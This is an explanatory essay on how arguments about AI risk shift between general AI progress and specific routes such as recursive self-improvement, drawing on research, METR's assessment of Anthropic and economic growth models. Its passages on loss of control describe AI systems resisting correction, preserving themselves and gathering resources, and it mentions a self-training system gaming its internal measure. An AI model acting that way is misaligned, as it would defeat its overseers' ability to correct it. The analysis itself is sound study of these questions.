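# How arguments about AI risk shift between AI progress in general and particular routes to danger

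## General progress, particular routes, and how a claim's scope can shift

Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) mix two kinds of claim. Some are about whether AI systems in general will keep getting more capable, whatever the cause. Others are about a particular process that might lead to much stronger AI or to disaster, such as AI systems designing their own successors. People who think AI is dangerous and people who think it is safe both sometimes use evidence about general progress to draw conclusions about a particular process, or the reverse, without explaining why the evidence supports the conclusion.

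Suppose a speaker at a public debate points out that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, have moved a 500,000-line piece of software called Bun from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The speaker concludes that AI will soon be rewriting itself, that each version will build a smarter one, and that the result will be a machine that nobody can stop and that wipes us out. An opponent answers that AI cannot improve itself for long because better chips take time to manufacture, so fears of an AI catastrophe are baseless. The Bun rewrite is real. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists it among recent feats of AI.

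The *scope* of a claim is the range of cases it covers, from AI progress of any kind down to one named process. A *general progress claim* is a claim that AI capabilities will, or will not, keep improving, whatever the cause. A *route claim* is a claim that a particular process will, or will not, lead to much stronger AI or to catastrophe. A *scope shift* happens when someone supports a claim of one scope and concludes a claim of another without stating the *bridging premise*, which would make the inference valid. The speaker needed something like "skill at porting software carries over to the whole of AI research, and nothing else holds that research back", plus a good deal more about control. The opponent needed "AI can become catastrophic only by improving itself". Leaving these premises out is a problem because both are debatable.

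### The chain of claims

The speaker's conclusion packs in at least six claims:

1. AI capabilities keep improving.
2. AI speeds up AI research.
3. The speed-up feeds itself.
4. Superintelligence follows.
5. People lose control.
6. Catastrophe results.

Support for continued improvement comes mostly from trends. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, a measure combining better chips, more spending on chips and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Their yearly factors are 1.5, 2.5 and 3, which multiply to 11.25, and they round down. The estimate doesn't establish how compute turns into ability, and they say frontier capabilities might grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between.

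*AI research acceleration* means that AI tools make AI research and development faster while people remain involved. Establishing that this is happening requires observing researchers at work, because rising test scores are not enough. Genewein and colleagues think it has begun, for instance in coding.

*Recursive self-improvement* is a more demanding idea, in which AI improves AI and each improvement raises the capacity for the next. Writers use the term loosely, for anything from AI-assisted coding to a loop with no people in it. An *intelligence explosion* occurs if the loop speeds itself up until capabilities far exceed human ones. The gains from artificial researchers would have to outweigh the growing difficulty of research and the waiting time for experiments and hardware, and there is no historical precedent on which to base a forecast. An intelligence explosion need not involve a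 *discontinuity*, a sudden jump in capability, because growth can be very fast and still continuous.

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time. A self-improvement loop might run for a while and then slow to a stop well below that level.

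Nor does capability by itself bring loss of control. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay out the usual reasoning. Developers struggle to specify what they want. Almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. So a system with a slightly wrong goal may resist correction, and one much cleverer than its overseers may resist successfully. Each of those sentences can fail while AI keeps improving. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the relation as a difference:

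G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the AI capabilities that matter, and C_control for the capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt AI systems. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap G widens. Safeguards may still be sufficient while the gap widens, and a gap that has stopped growing may already be unsafe. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand and nobody can compute a risk from it.

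An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. An accident or loss of control leads to one only if the harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail and, usually, recovery fails too. Sienicki and Sienicki write of this sequence that "each arrow requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument." They count three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in comfort but no longer control their future. Swoboda and colleagues reserve "existential risk" for extinction. They also find that writers on both sides of the debate seem to use "existential" interchangeably with milder or vaguer words, including Yoshua Bengio, who warns of the danger, and Aidan Gomez, who criticises the attention it gets. A claim's scope can therefore also shift in how severe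 an outcome it covers.

Many arguments for catastrophic risk don't need every link. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish misuse and accidents from AI with goals of its own, and misuse doesn't require superintelligence. They cite an experiment in which researchers used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. For AI with bad goals, AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists an intelligence explosion as only one of the ways superhuman systems might gain the power to destroy humanity. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise treat power-seeking by advanced systems as an argument in its own right. If the third link fails, one argument for catastrophic risk therefore fails with it, but others are unaffected.

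### Four pathways to superintelligence

The fourth link has routes of its own. Genewein and colleagues start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks, and describe four pathways from there to superintelligence:

- Scaling: bigger models, more data, more computing power. Only this pathway has a past trend to extrapolate. The uncertainty is about what further scale buys.
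- New paradigms: architectures or training methods that depart sharply from today's large pretrained networks. Forecasting these is close to impossible.
- Multi-agent collectives: many AGI-level agents that together can do what no member could, much as a research institute outdoes any single scientist. They might take the form of an *agent swarm*, a large number of AI agents working in parallel and exchanging information.
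- Recursive improvement: AI systems speeding up AI research, up to the point of improving themselves without people. Capabilities could explode, or the process could taper off quickly.

Progress may happen on all four pathways at once, and progress on one can speed up another. For example, cheaper computing power lets a company run more agents, which can then do more research. The pathways can also substitute for each other. If scaling reaches a limit, researchers may well work harder on new paradigms.

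The borders between pathways are also blurry. Genewein and colleagues classify a group of agents that divides up its work as a collective, unless the group reinvests what it saves in further specialisation, in which case they count it as recursive improvement. Some obstacles would also hinder several pathways at once. A shortage of computing power would hurt scaling, agent collectives and recursive improvement, since larger groups of agents need more of it, as do the experiments a self-improving system would run.

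All four lead to superintelligence, which is still two links short of catastrophe.

### What follows from what

If any of the four pathways works, AI capabilities improve, but they can also improve even if some or all of the pathways fail. Genewein and colleagues describe such a future, with large-scale AI progress but no superintelligence, and call it "cognitive industrialization". Suppose the best systems stop getting better but the cost of running them keeps falling at least fourfold a year. At the fourfold rate, a job that takes a billion dollars of computing today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten.

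General progress counts a little in favour of each route, because it rules out a stall. Someone who gives continued progress an 80% chance and an intelligence explosion a 20% chance should raise the chance of an explosion to 25% (0.2 divided by 0.8) if they learn only that progress continued. That update is much smaller than the one people tend to make in debate, where a striking new result can seem to settle the matter.

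If one route fails, very little follows about the others. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nearly all believers in superintelligence fall back on self-improvement when pushed on how anyone would build it, and that this is a sleight of hand. A reader named Steven, who works on superintelligence safety and shares Newport's doubts about large language models, replied under the essay that other routes remain. Human brains run on some algorithm. If researchers found it and put it on chips, they could speed it up and scale it up, which Steven thinks would produce superintelligence "even without" recursive self-improvement. Steven may be wrong about how hard that is, but refuting self-improvement would not show that he is. Even if each route is unlikely to work, it can still be likely that at least one of them will.

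If AI capabilities stopped improving altogether, we could validly infer that no particular pathway to superintelligence could succeed. People could still misuse the systems they already had.

### A test for scope shifts

An argument contains a scope shift if it meets three conditions:

1. Two claims of different scope are in play.
2. The speaker gives support for one of them.
3. The speaker concludes the other and states no bridging premise.

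Real arguments are messier than the invented debate. In a later essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport says that scaling language models will not be nearly enough for superintelligence, dismisses self-improvement as an old trope, and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from the AI companies. The essay moves in two steps from doubts about two routes to a forecast about catastrophe in general. The first step is from those doubts to the conclusion that superintelligence is not near. Newport gives a bridging premise for this step, whether or not it is true, by saying that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is many key innovations away. The second step, from that conclusion to the forecast, needs the premise that a near-term catastrophe would require superintelligence. Newport does not state this premise, and the chemical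 weapons experiment is a reason to question it, so by the test the essay shifts scope only at this step. The omission is easy to understand, since Newport was answering Anthropic employees who had, on Newport's account, named superintelligence as the threat.

On the other side, a commenter under *Mottes and baileys in AI discourse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends something close to a scope shift as a tactic. The commenter says campaigners should tell television audiences that a list of admired people oppose building superintelligence and, alongside this, that a rogue superintelligence might kill everyone. They should usually not spend airtime explaining that some people on the list don't believe the second claim. The names support the broad claim that superintelligence should not be built, for whatever reason, but viewers come away thinking that the same people endorse a claim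 about a particular route to extinction. The commenter would stop short of stating that falsehood outright, so viewers infer it themselves and critics have no false statement to quote.

An argument that fails the test is missing a premise that someone still has to supply, but its conclusion may be true. People regularly leave out premises because they expect the audience to share them, and the missing premise is often available and true.

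Openly changing one's mind looks similar to shifting a claim's scope, but it is different. Someone who says they used to fear an intelligence explosion, and gives reasons for now fearing misuse, has supported each claim separately. The problem arises if they keep using the old reasons to support the new fear.

Generalising is also legitimate, as long as the speaker states the premise that justifies it. A sceptic could argue that no serious route to superintelligence will work, because all of them need far more computing power and the supply cannot grow that much. The premise is broad enough to support the conclusion, and an opponent can see which claim to dispute, probably by arguing that new paradigms might need less computing power.

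### Equivocation, straw men, and the motte and bailey

Scope shifts are related to several better-known fallacies, including *equivocation*, which is using one word in two senses as if it had only one. Equivocation is a common way to shift scope, since a word like "self-improvement" can mean something modest in the evidence and something dramatic in the conclusion. But the invented debaters changed the subject without using any word in two senses.

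A *straw man* is a position that nobody in the debate holds, which a critic attacks because it is easy to beat. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), distinguishes it from the "weak man", a position that some people do hold but that represents their side badly. A sceptic who refutes the intelligence explosion and then declares AI safe may be attacking neither. The opponent may believe in the explosion, and the refutation may be sound. The sceptic's mistake is to assume that refuting this one route to danger also rules out the others.

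This shift most resembles the *motte and bailey*. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named it after a type of medieval castle. When attacked, the castle's owners leave the bailey, which is pleasant land but hard to defend, for the motte, a dank stone tower, and return once the attackers give up. Shackel criticized philosophers who held exciting doctrines, such as that truth is a product of power, but fell back on dull ones when pressed, such as that institutions influence which statements people accept. The AI version would be to assert that AI systems will improve themselves beyond anyone's control, retreat under questioning to "AI is advancing fast and could be dangerous", and return to the first claim once the questioner has gone.

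In a motte and bailey, someone under pressure moves back and forth between a bold claim and a safer one. A scope shift can happen just once, within a single paragraph, without any criticism to prompt it. It can also move from a narrow claim to a broad one, as the sceptic's does, without retreating to a safer claim.

The accusation can be unfair. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, another LessWrong post, imagines three groups that share a label. Group A consistently defends a sensible claim, group B consistently defends a crazy one, and group C asserts the crazy claim but retreats to the sensible one when challenged. A critic who has met group C then accuses a member of group A, who cannot rebut the charge because any sensible statement they link to looks like another retreat. Some commenters were less forgiving, and one thought it fair to suspect a moderate who benefits from allies'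 wild claims and won't say they are wrong even when challenged.

That is a reasonable suspicion about a person's candour, but it does not show a mistake in an argument. Another commenter would accept the charge only when the same person moves between the two claims, within one work or across works meant to be consistent. The three-part test needs the same restriction. If one researcher warns about AI progress in general and a colleague predicts an intelligence explosion, neither has shifted scope, even if the public often takes them to be making the same argument.

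## Words that name both a broad and a narrow process

A scope shift can happen inside a single term, and listeners may notice nothing because the wording never changes. "Recursive self-improvement", or RSI, is a current example. People use it in at least three senses:

- **Assisted:** AI systems contribute to building the next AI systems. This is AI research acceleration under another name.
- **Compounding:** each improvement raises the capacity for the next, with or without people taking part.
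- **Autonomous:** an AI system designs and trains its own successor without people.

The other two senses are special cases of the assisted sense, and neither implies the other. Improvements could compound at a company full of human researchers, while an AI working alone might build a slightly better successor and then make no further progress.

### From Good's machine to today's agents

The idea is older than the phrase. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes a 1965 passage in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it stayed docile. Good's argument starts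 from a machine that is already superhuman, so it doesn't cover software that helps programmers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known people warning about AI, developed the idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the 2000s under the name "seed AI". *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) summarises his idea as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on some task. That is the compounding sense of RSI. The paper also describes a 2015 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Its lowest level is self-modification, in which a system changes its own code without necessarily performing better, as some computer viruses do. Weak RSI improves performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. Strong RSI improves the ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues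 put virtually all of today's language models and agents in the weak class and say that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one.

Engineers now often use a looser definition. For Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, a system performs RSI when it modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the changed version for later tasks and further modifications. They write one round as

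U(A_t; D) → A_{t+1}

where A_t is the system in round t (the model plus its tools, memory, skills and code), U is the update procedure and D is a list of design choices. One of their examples, A-MEM, adds notes to a memory store and revises the links between them. Nothing in the formula requires a round to achieve as much as the round before. A system that gained 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, could run forever without ever gaining 20, and it would still count. Zhou and colleagues say the appeal of RSI is that an improvement might make the system better at producing further improvements. So the property that makes people care about RSI is one that their definition doesn't demand.

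### What 1,250 papers call self-improvement

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. Their complaint is that labels like "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" hide enormous differences in ambition and risk. They first ask what the system improves:

| What improves | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour during use | 393 | Self-Refine: a model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it |
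| The model itself, through training | 340 | Self-Rewarding Language Models: a model grades its own answers and trains on the grades |
| The evaluator, which defines "better" | 318 | Red Queen Gödel Machine: agents and the criteria for judging them evolve together |
| AI research | 139 | AlphaEvolve: a coding agent finds better algorithms, some of which Google uses in its AI infrastructure |
| Theory, limits and safety | 60 | (no single kind of system) |

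They then ask how far the loop is closed, based on who or what checks the improvements. With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews each change. With a *human on the loop*, an automatic signal such as a test suite selects the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a *closed loop*, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review.

Chen and colleagues' main distinction is between *bounded self-refinement*, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, and *open-ended* RSI, which also changes the standard or the mechanism of improvement. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind, usually with a human on the loop. The exact proportions are less informative, because they depend on the search terms and leave out AI companies' unpublished internal work.

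Self-Refine is at the modest end because the model's weights stay fixed and the gain disappears when the task is over. Self-criticism without an outside check also tends to become repetitive. Chen and colleagues describe the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds and the amount of informational change fell by 55%. When researchers added a single verification step in round three, the amount of change increased again.

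The most ambitious published case is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model. Post-training is the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Over several weeks and four rounds, the system proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched the runs, evaluated the results and chose what to keep, all without human intervention. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, candidates were setting records on the system's internal measure without improving on the external one, and the system began to penalize candidates for such records. Chen and colleagues consider it the closest published system to AI that develops AI from end to end. But it did not design a successor from scratch, because people had set the objective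 and the space of options, and post-training starts with an existing model.

"More than a thousand recent papers study self-improving AI" is therefore a fair summary of the survey, but readers who take "self-improving AI" to mean machines that build their successors will misunderstand what almost all of those papers study.

### Anthropic's continuum

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" "erupted on social media" in June 2026, according to the explainer *RSI Is the New AGI*. The cause was *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on how far it has automated its own AI development. Anthropic uses the phrase in the autonomous sense, to mean an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The essay says "We are not there yet" and that getting there is not inevitable.

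The essay lays out a continuum. Until 2023, people wrote the code. Then chatbots produced snippets that people copied into their code, and from 2025 coding agents edited whole files. Agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "closing the loop", is dated "20XX".

Most of the evidence is about the stages before the last one. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also cites measurements by the evaluation group METR of the length of tasks AI can complete.

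Closing the loop also requires judgement about what to work on, and the evidence that AI has this judgement is weaker. In one project, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

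Anthropic also asked various models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's move 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

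Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) was less careful than the essay it described. It said that, according to the essay, AI "soon [...] will be able to advance itself without human involvement", whereas Anthropic had written that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The Axios headline, however, is about AI that *helps* build its successors, which had been happening for years.

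Heusser (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post on a software consultancy's blog, accuses the AI companies of subtly changing the definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Heusser says RSI used to mean an AI that trains itself and keeps getting better, but now means an AI that gathers the data, sets up the training run and produces the next model, which might be only slightly better and cost much more. Heusser calls it equivocation, or "a very fancy lie", to let an audience hear the grand meaning while keeping the modest one to fall back on.

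The complaint is partly right, because Anthropic's definition leaves out Yudkowsky's requirement that the capacity to improve should itself grow. But Anthropic's definition requires more autonomy than Yudkowsky's, and Anthropic states it near the top of the essay and denies having met it, so the charge of keeping a meaning in reserve doesn't fit. That charge may fit other speakers better, because the industry has no common usage. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some leading companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement as RSI, while others count only the fully autonomous kind.

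A continuum can describe gradual change honestly if the speaker says which point on it the evidence has reached. But evidence for one point doesn't by itself establish the next. Getting from "Claude writes most of the code" to "Claude will design its successor" takes another premise, for example that research judgement will improve the way coding did. Anthropic states this premise, suggesting that "research taste" may be one more thing that AI fails at for a while and then gets good at, and calls this the less conservative reading of its data. It also describes a future in which people keep setting the research directions, and thinks the current evidence points to that future. By the three-part test, the essay contains no scope shift on this point, although the 20% result is a reason to doubt the premise. Someone who quotes the 80% figure alone as a sign that the loop is about to close has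 shifted scope.

### Two kinds of intelligence

Other words in the debate cause the same trouble. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, a report for policymakers, had to ask "Which singularity do you mean?" before assessing arguments about a technological singularity. Philosophers have argued most closely over the word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard case for existential risk like this:

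1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the *orthogonality thesis*.)
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument needs "intelligence" to mean the same thing in both. They say that in premise 1 it means *general* intelligence, the range of abilities humans have, but to a greater degree. In premise 2 it means *instrumental* intelligence, skill at reaching whatever goal the agent has.

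If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, a superintelligence should be able to reflect on its goals and change them, sometimes on ethical grounds, as people can. It is then not obvious that it could have just any goal. If the word means instrumental intelligence throughout, a system can be superhuman without being dangerous. A superhuman chess program threatens nobody because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to work out that money, electricity or a dead opponent would help it win. Müller and Cannon argue that there is no reason why an AI that can widen its view that far would stop before asking whether winning matters. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a Go program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

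They reject only this argument and allow that a highly capable instrumental AI could still do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI can think both thoughts and that the question is which of them will change its behaviour. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips considers switching to the preservation of ecosystems. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips that would result. Keeping its goal will usually produce more of them, so it does not switch. The AI has reflected, but the reflection served the goal it already had, so instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Häggström allows for odd exceptions, such as a stronger AI threatening to destroy every paperclip unless the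 first one changes its goal. Changing would then lead to more paperclips.

LessWrong readers made a similar point when they discussed the paper under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*. One wrote that agents can consider any proposition, "but that doesn't mean they'll be moved by them". Another observed that humans are all generally intelligent and have had goals ranging from proving Fermat's last theorem to genocide. Human experience thus supports Müller and Cannon's claim that intelligent beings revise their goals, but gives little reason to expect the revised goals to be kind.

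Häggström admits "a bit of circularity" in the paperclip reasoning, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. The reasoning would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if all three were true, people would be safe only if the true morality favoured our survival. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) also rejects this objection, arguing that it rests on a misunderstanding of what follows from the link between moral judgement and motivation.

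Müller and Cannon did find a gap in the argument as they wrote it. The argument needs a further premise, something like "thinking about its goals would not reliably lead a superintelligence to goals that are good for humans". Häggström gives a decent reason to believe this premise, but how strong that reason is depends on unsettled questions in moral philosophy.

Even with this repair, the argument doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says people slide from the modest thesis that a superintelligence could in theory have any goal to a stronger one that makes hostile AI seem more likely than the evidence warrants. Premise 1 has a similar problem. A LessWrong commenter objected that most people who worry about AI believe only that a superintelligence *could* escape human control, not that it definitely would.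 A reply from the paper's side said that the premise did mean "definitely", but that perhaps the argument doesn't require it.

### "Recursive self-improvement has begun"

This sentence is true in one sense of the term, unproven in another and, on the public evidence, false in the third.

In the assisted sense, the sentence is true if AI has contributed to later AI. Anthropic's code figures would be enough to show this even if the true numbers were much lower. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. A ban on RSI in this sense would outlaw ordinary work at AI companies. The sentence would still be true in this sense if AI progress stalled next year.

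A claim in the compounding sense needs evidence that improvements made by AI have made later improvements easier to find. Better models aren't enough, since extra computing power or staff could explain them. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. So newer models are much better at one piece of AI research, but the test doesn't measure how much of that gain came from work by earlier models. A more direct test would give equally skilled teams the same computing power but different generations of AI, compare how much each team improved the next model, and then repeat the comparison with the models they had built. AlphaEvolve's contributions to Google's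 AI infrastructure show that AI can improve the systems used to develop AI, but not whether later rounds of improvement achieve more than earlier ones.

The autonomous sense would require a documented case of an AI system choosing its own research directions, then designing and training a successor at least as capable as itself, without people setting the objective or approving the steps. A-Evolve-Training falls short of this, and in June 2026 Anthropic said that its own systems did too. ABC News reported that by September Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. "Leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Even if that figure reached 100%, people would still be writing the prompts and supervising the work.

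## From faster AI research to an intelligence explosion

In November 2026 an outside group reported that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Many commentators concluded that an intelligence explosion was closer than they had thought. That conclusion follows only if each gain in capability speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down, which a measured speed-up can't establish, however large it is.

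### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic supplied free AI usage but paid METR nothing. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

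METR concluded that Anthropic is likely improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main measurement behind this uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny lists these estimates:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
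| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The low end of the second row shows hardly any acceleration. METR suggests that the figure in the third row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

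METR also guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that is a share of the extra speed, AI contributes about 0.7 of the 0.9 added to the old rate, and without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025, when the acceleration began. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

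Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

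Some people saw other patterns in the public part. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page started in 2024 and still updated, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the slope of OpenAI's scores also roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, then held steady. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's slope doubled about a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's shouldn't be the same one-off gain arriving late. Another user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that METR's chart fits a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one.

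METR's view of late 2025 is compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation, at least for the start of the acceleration. If that explanation is right for the whole period, the doubling is real but has little to do with AI improving AI.

The claim also became slightly broader as it reached the public. According to the summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. That line omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, although much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work.

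### When a speed-up feeds itself

Suppose METR is right on every point. Whether the speed-up will then grow depends on two quantities, which a simple model can make explicit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S be software capability, which rises when researchers find ways to get the same performance out of less computing power. Let L be the amount of research labour, and c a constant. Then S improves at the rate

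dS/dt = c · L^a · S^(1 − b)

The exponent a is the return to research effort. If a is 0.6, doubling the labour makes progress about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), perhaps because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b is how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

(dS/dt) / S = c · L^a · S^(−b)

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as S rises. This is the usual pattern in the economy: in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required more and more research effort. Now let AI do the research, and let AI labour grow in proportion to S. Putting S in place of L gives

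growth rate ∝ S^(a − b)

If a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the exponent is 0.1, so ten doublings of S (roughly a thousandfold improvement) double the growth rate, because 2^(10 × 0.1) = 2. If a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, the exponent is −0.1 and the same ten doublings halve the growth rate. AI does all the research in both cases, so in this model progress can slow down even when research is fully automated, though Cunningham and colleagues observe that some people, including I. J. Good, have treated full automation as enough for an explosion.

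The bridging premise is therefore that a is greater than b, and stays greater for long enough to matter. A company whose progress has just doubled could be on either side of that line. When it brings AI into its research, L goes up in one step. Doubling the growth rate takes about 3.2 times as much effective labour if a is 0.6, and about 5.7 times as much if a is 0.4, and nobody can measure effective AI labour well enough to say which of these happened. Afterwards the two cases drift apart slowly. The table shows the growth rate as a multiple of what it was before the speed-up, with b at 0.5:

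| Doublings of S since the speed-up | a = 0.6 | a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

AECI points rise roughly with the logarithm of S, so doubling the growth rate of S would double the points gained each year. Every figure in the first three rows lies inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If S was tripling each year before the speed-up, four doublings would take a little over a year in the first case and nearly a year and a half in the second. By the tenth doubling, S is growing at four times its original rate in the first case and has returned to its original rate in the second. In the first case, S reaches infinity in the equation after about four and a half years, which meets Cunningham and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, although in reality some resource would run short before then.

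Anthropic has put a cautious version of the premise into its safety thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes the wording, which sets two conditions. AI capabilities must progress at double the rate expected without significant AI contributions, and automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that if the trend continues it "could lead to even greater acceleration". The second condition excludes a doubling that came from extra staff or chips. It doesn't distinguish between the two columns of the table, since AI causes the whole doubling in both. That seems right for an early warning, because a threshold that required proof that a exceeds b would probably trigger too late.

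Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold is in dispute. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

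### How strong the loop is now

The simple model assumes that AI labour keeps pace with S. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate that relationship instead. In their version, acceleration sustains itself, without growth in staff or computing power, if

(return to research) × (research effort gained from AI capability) × (AI capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third factor at about 6.5, based on the relation between computing power and ECI scores. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

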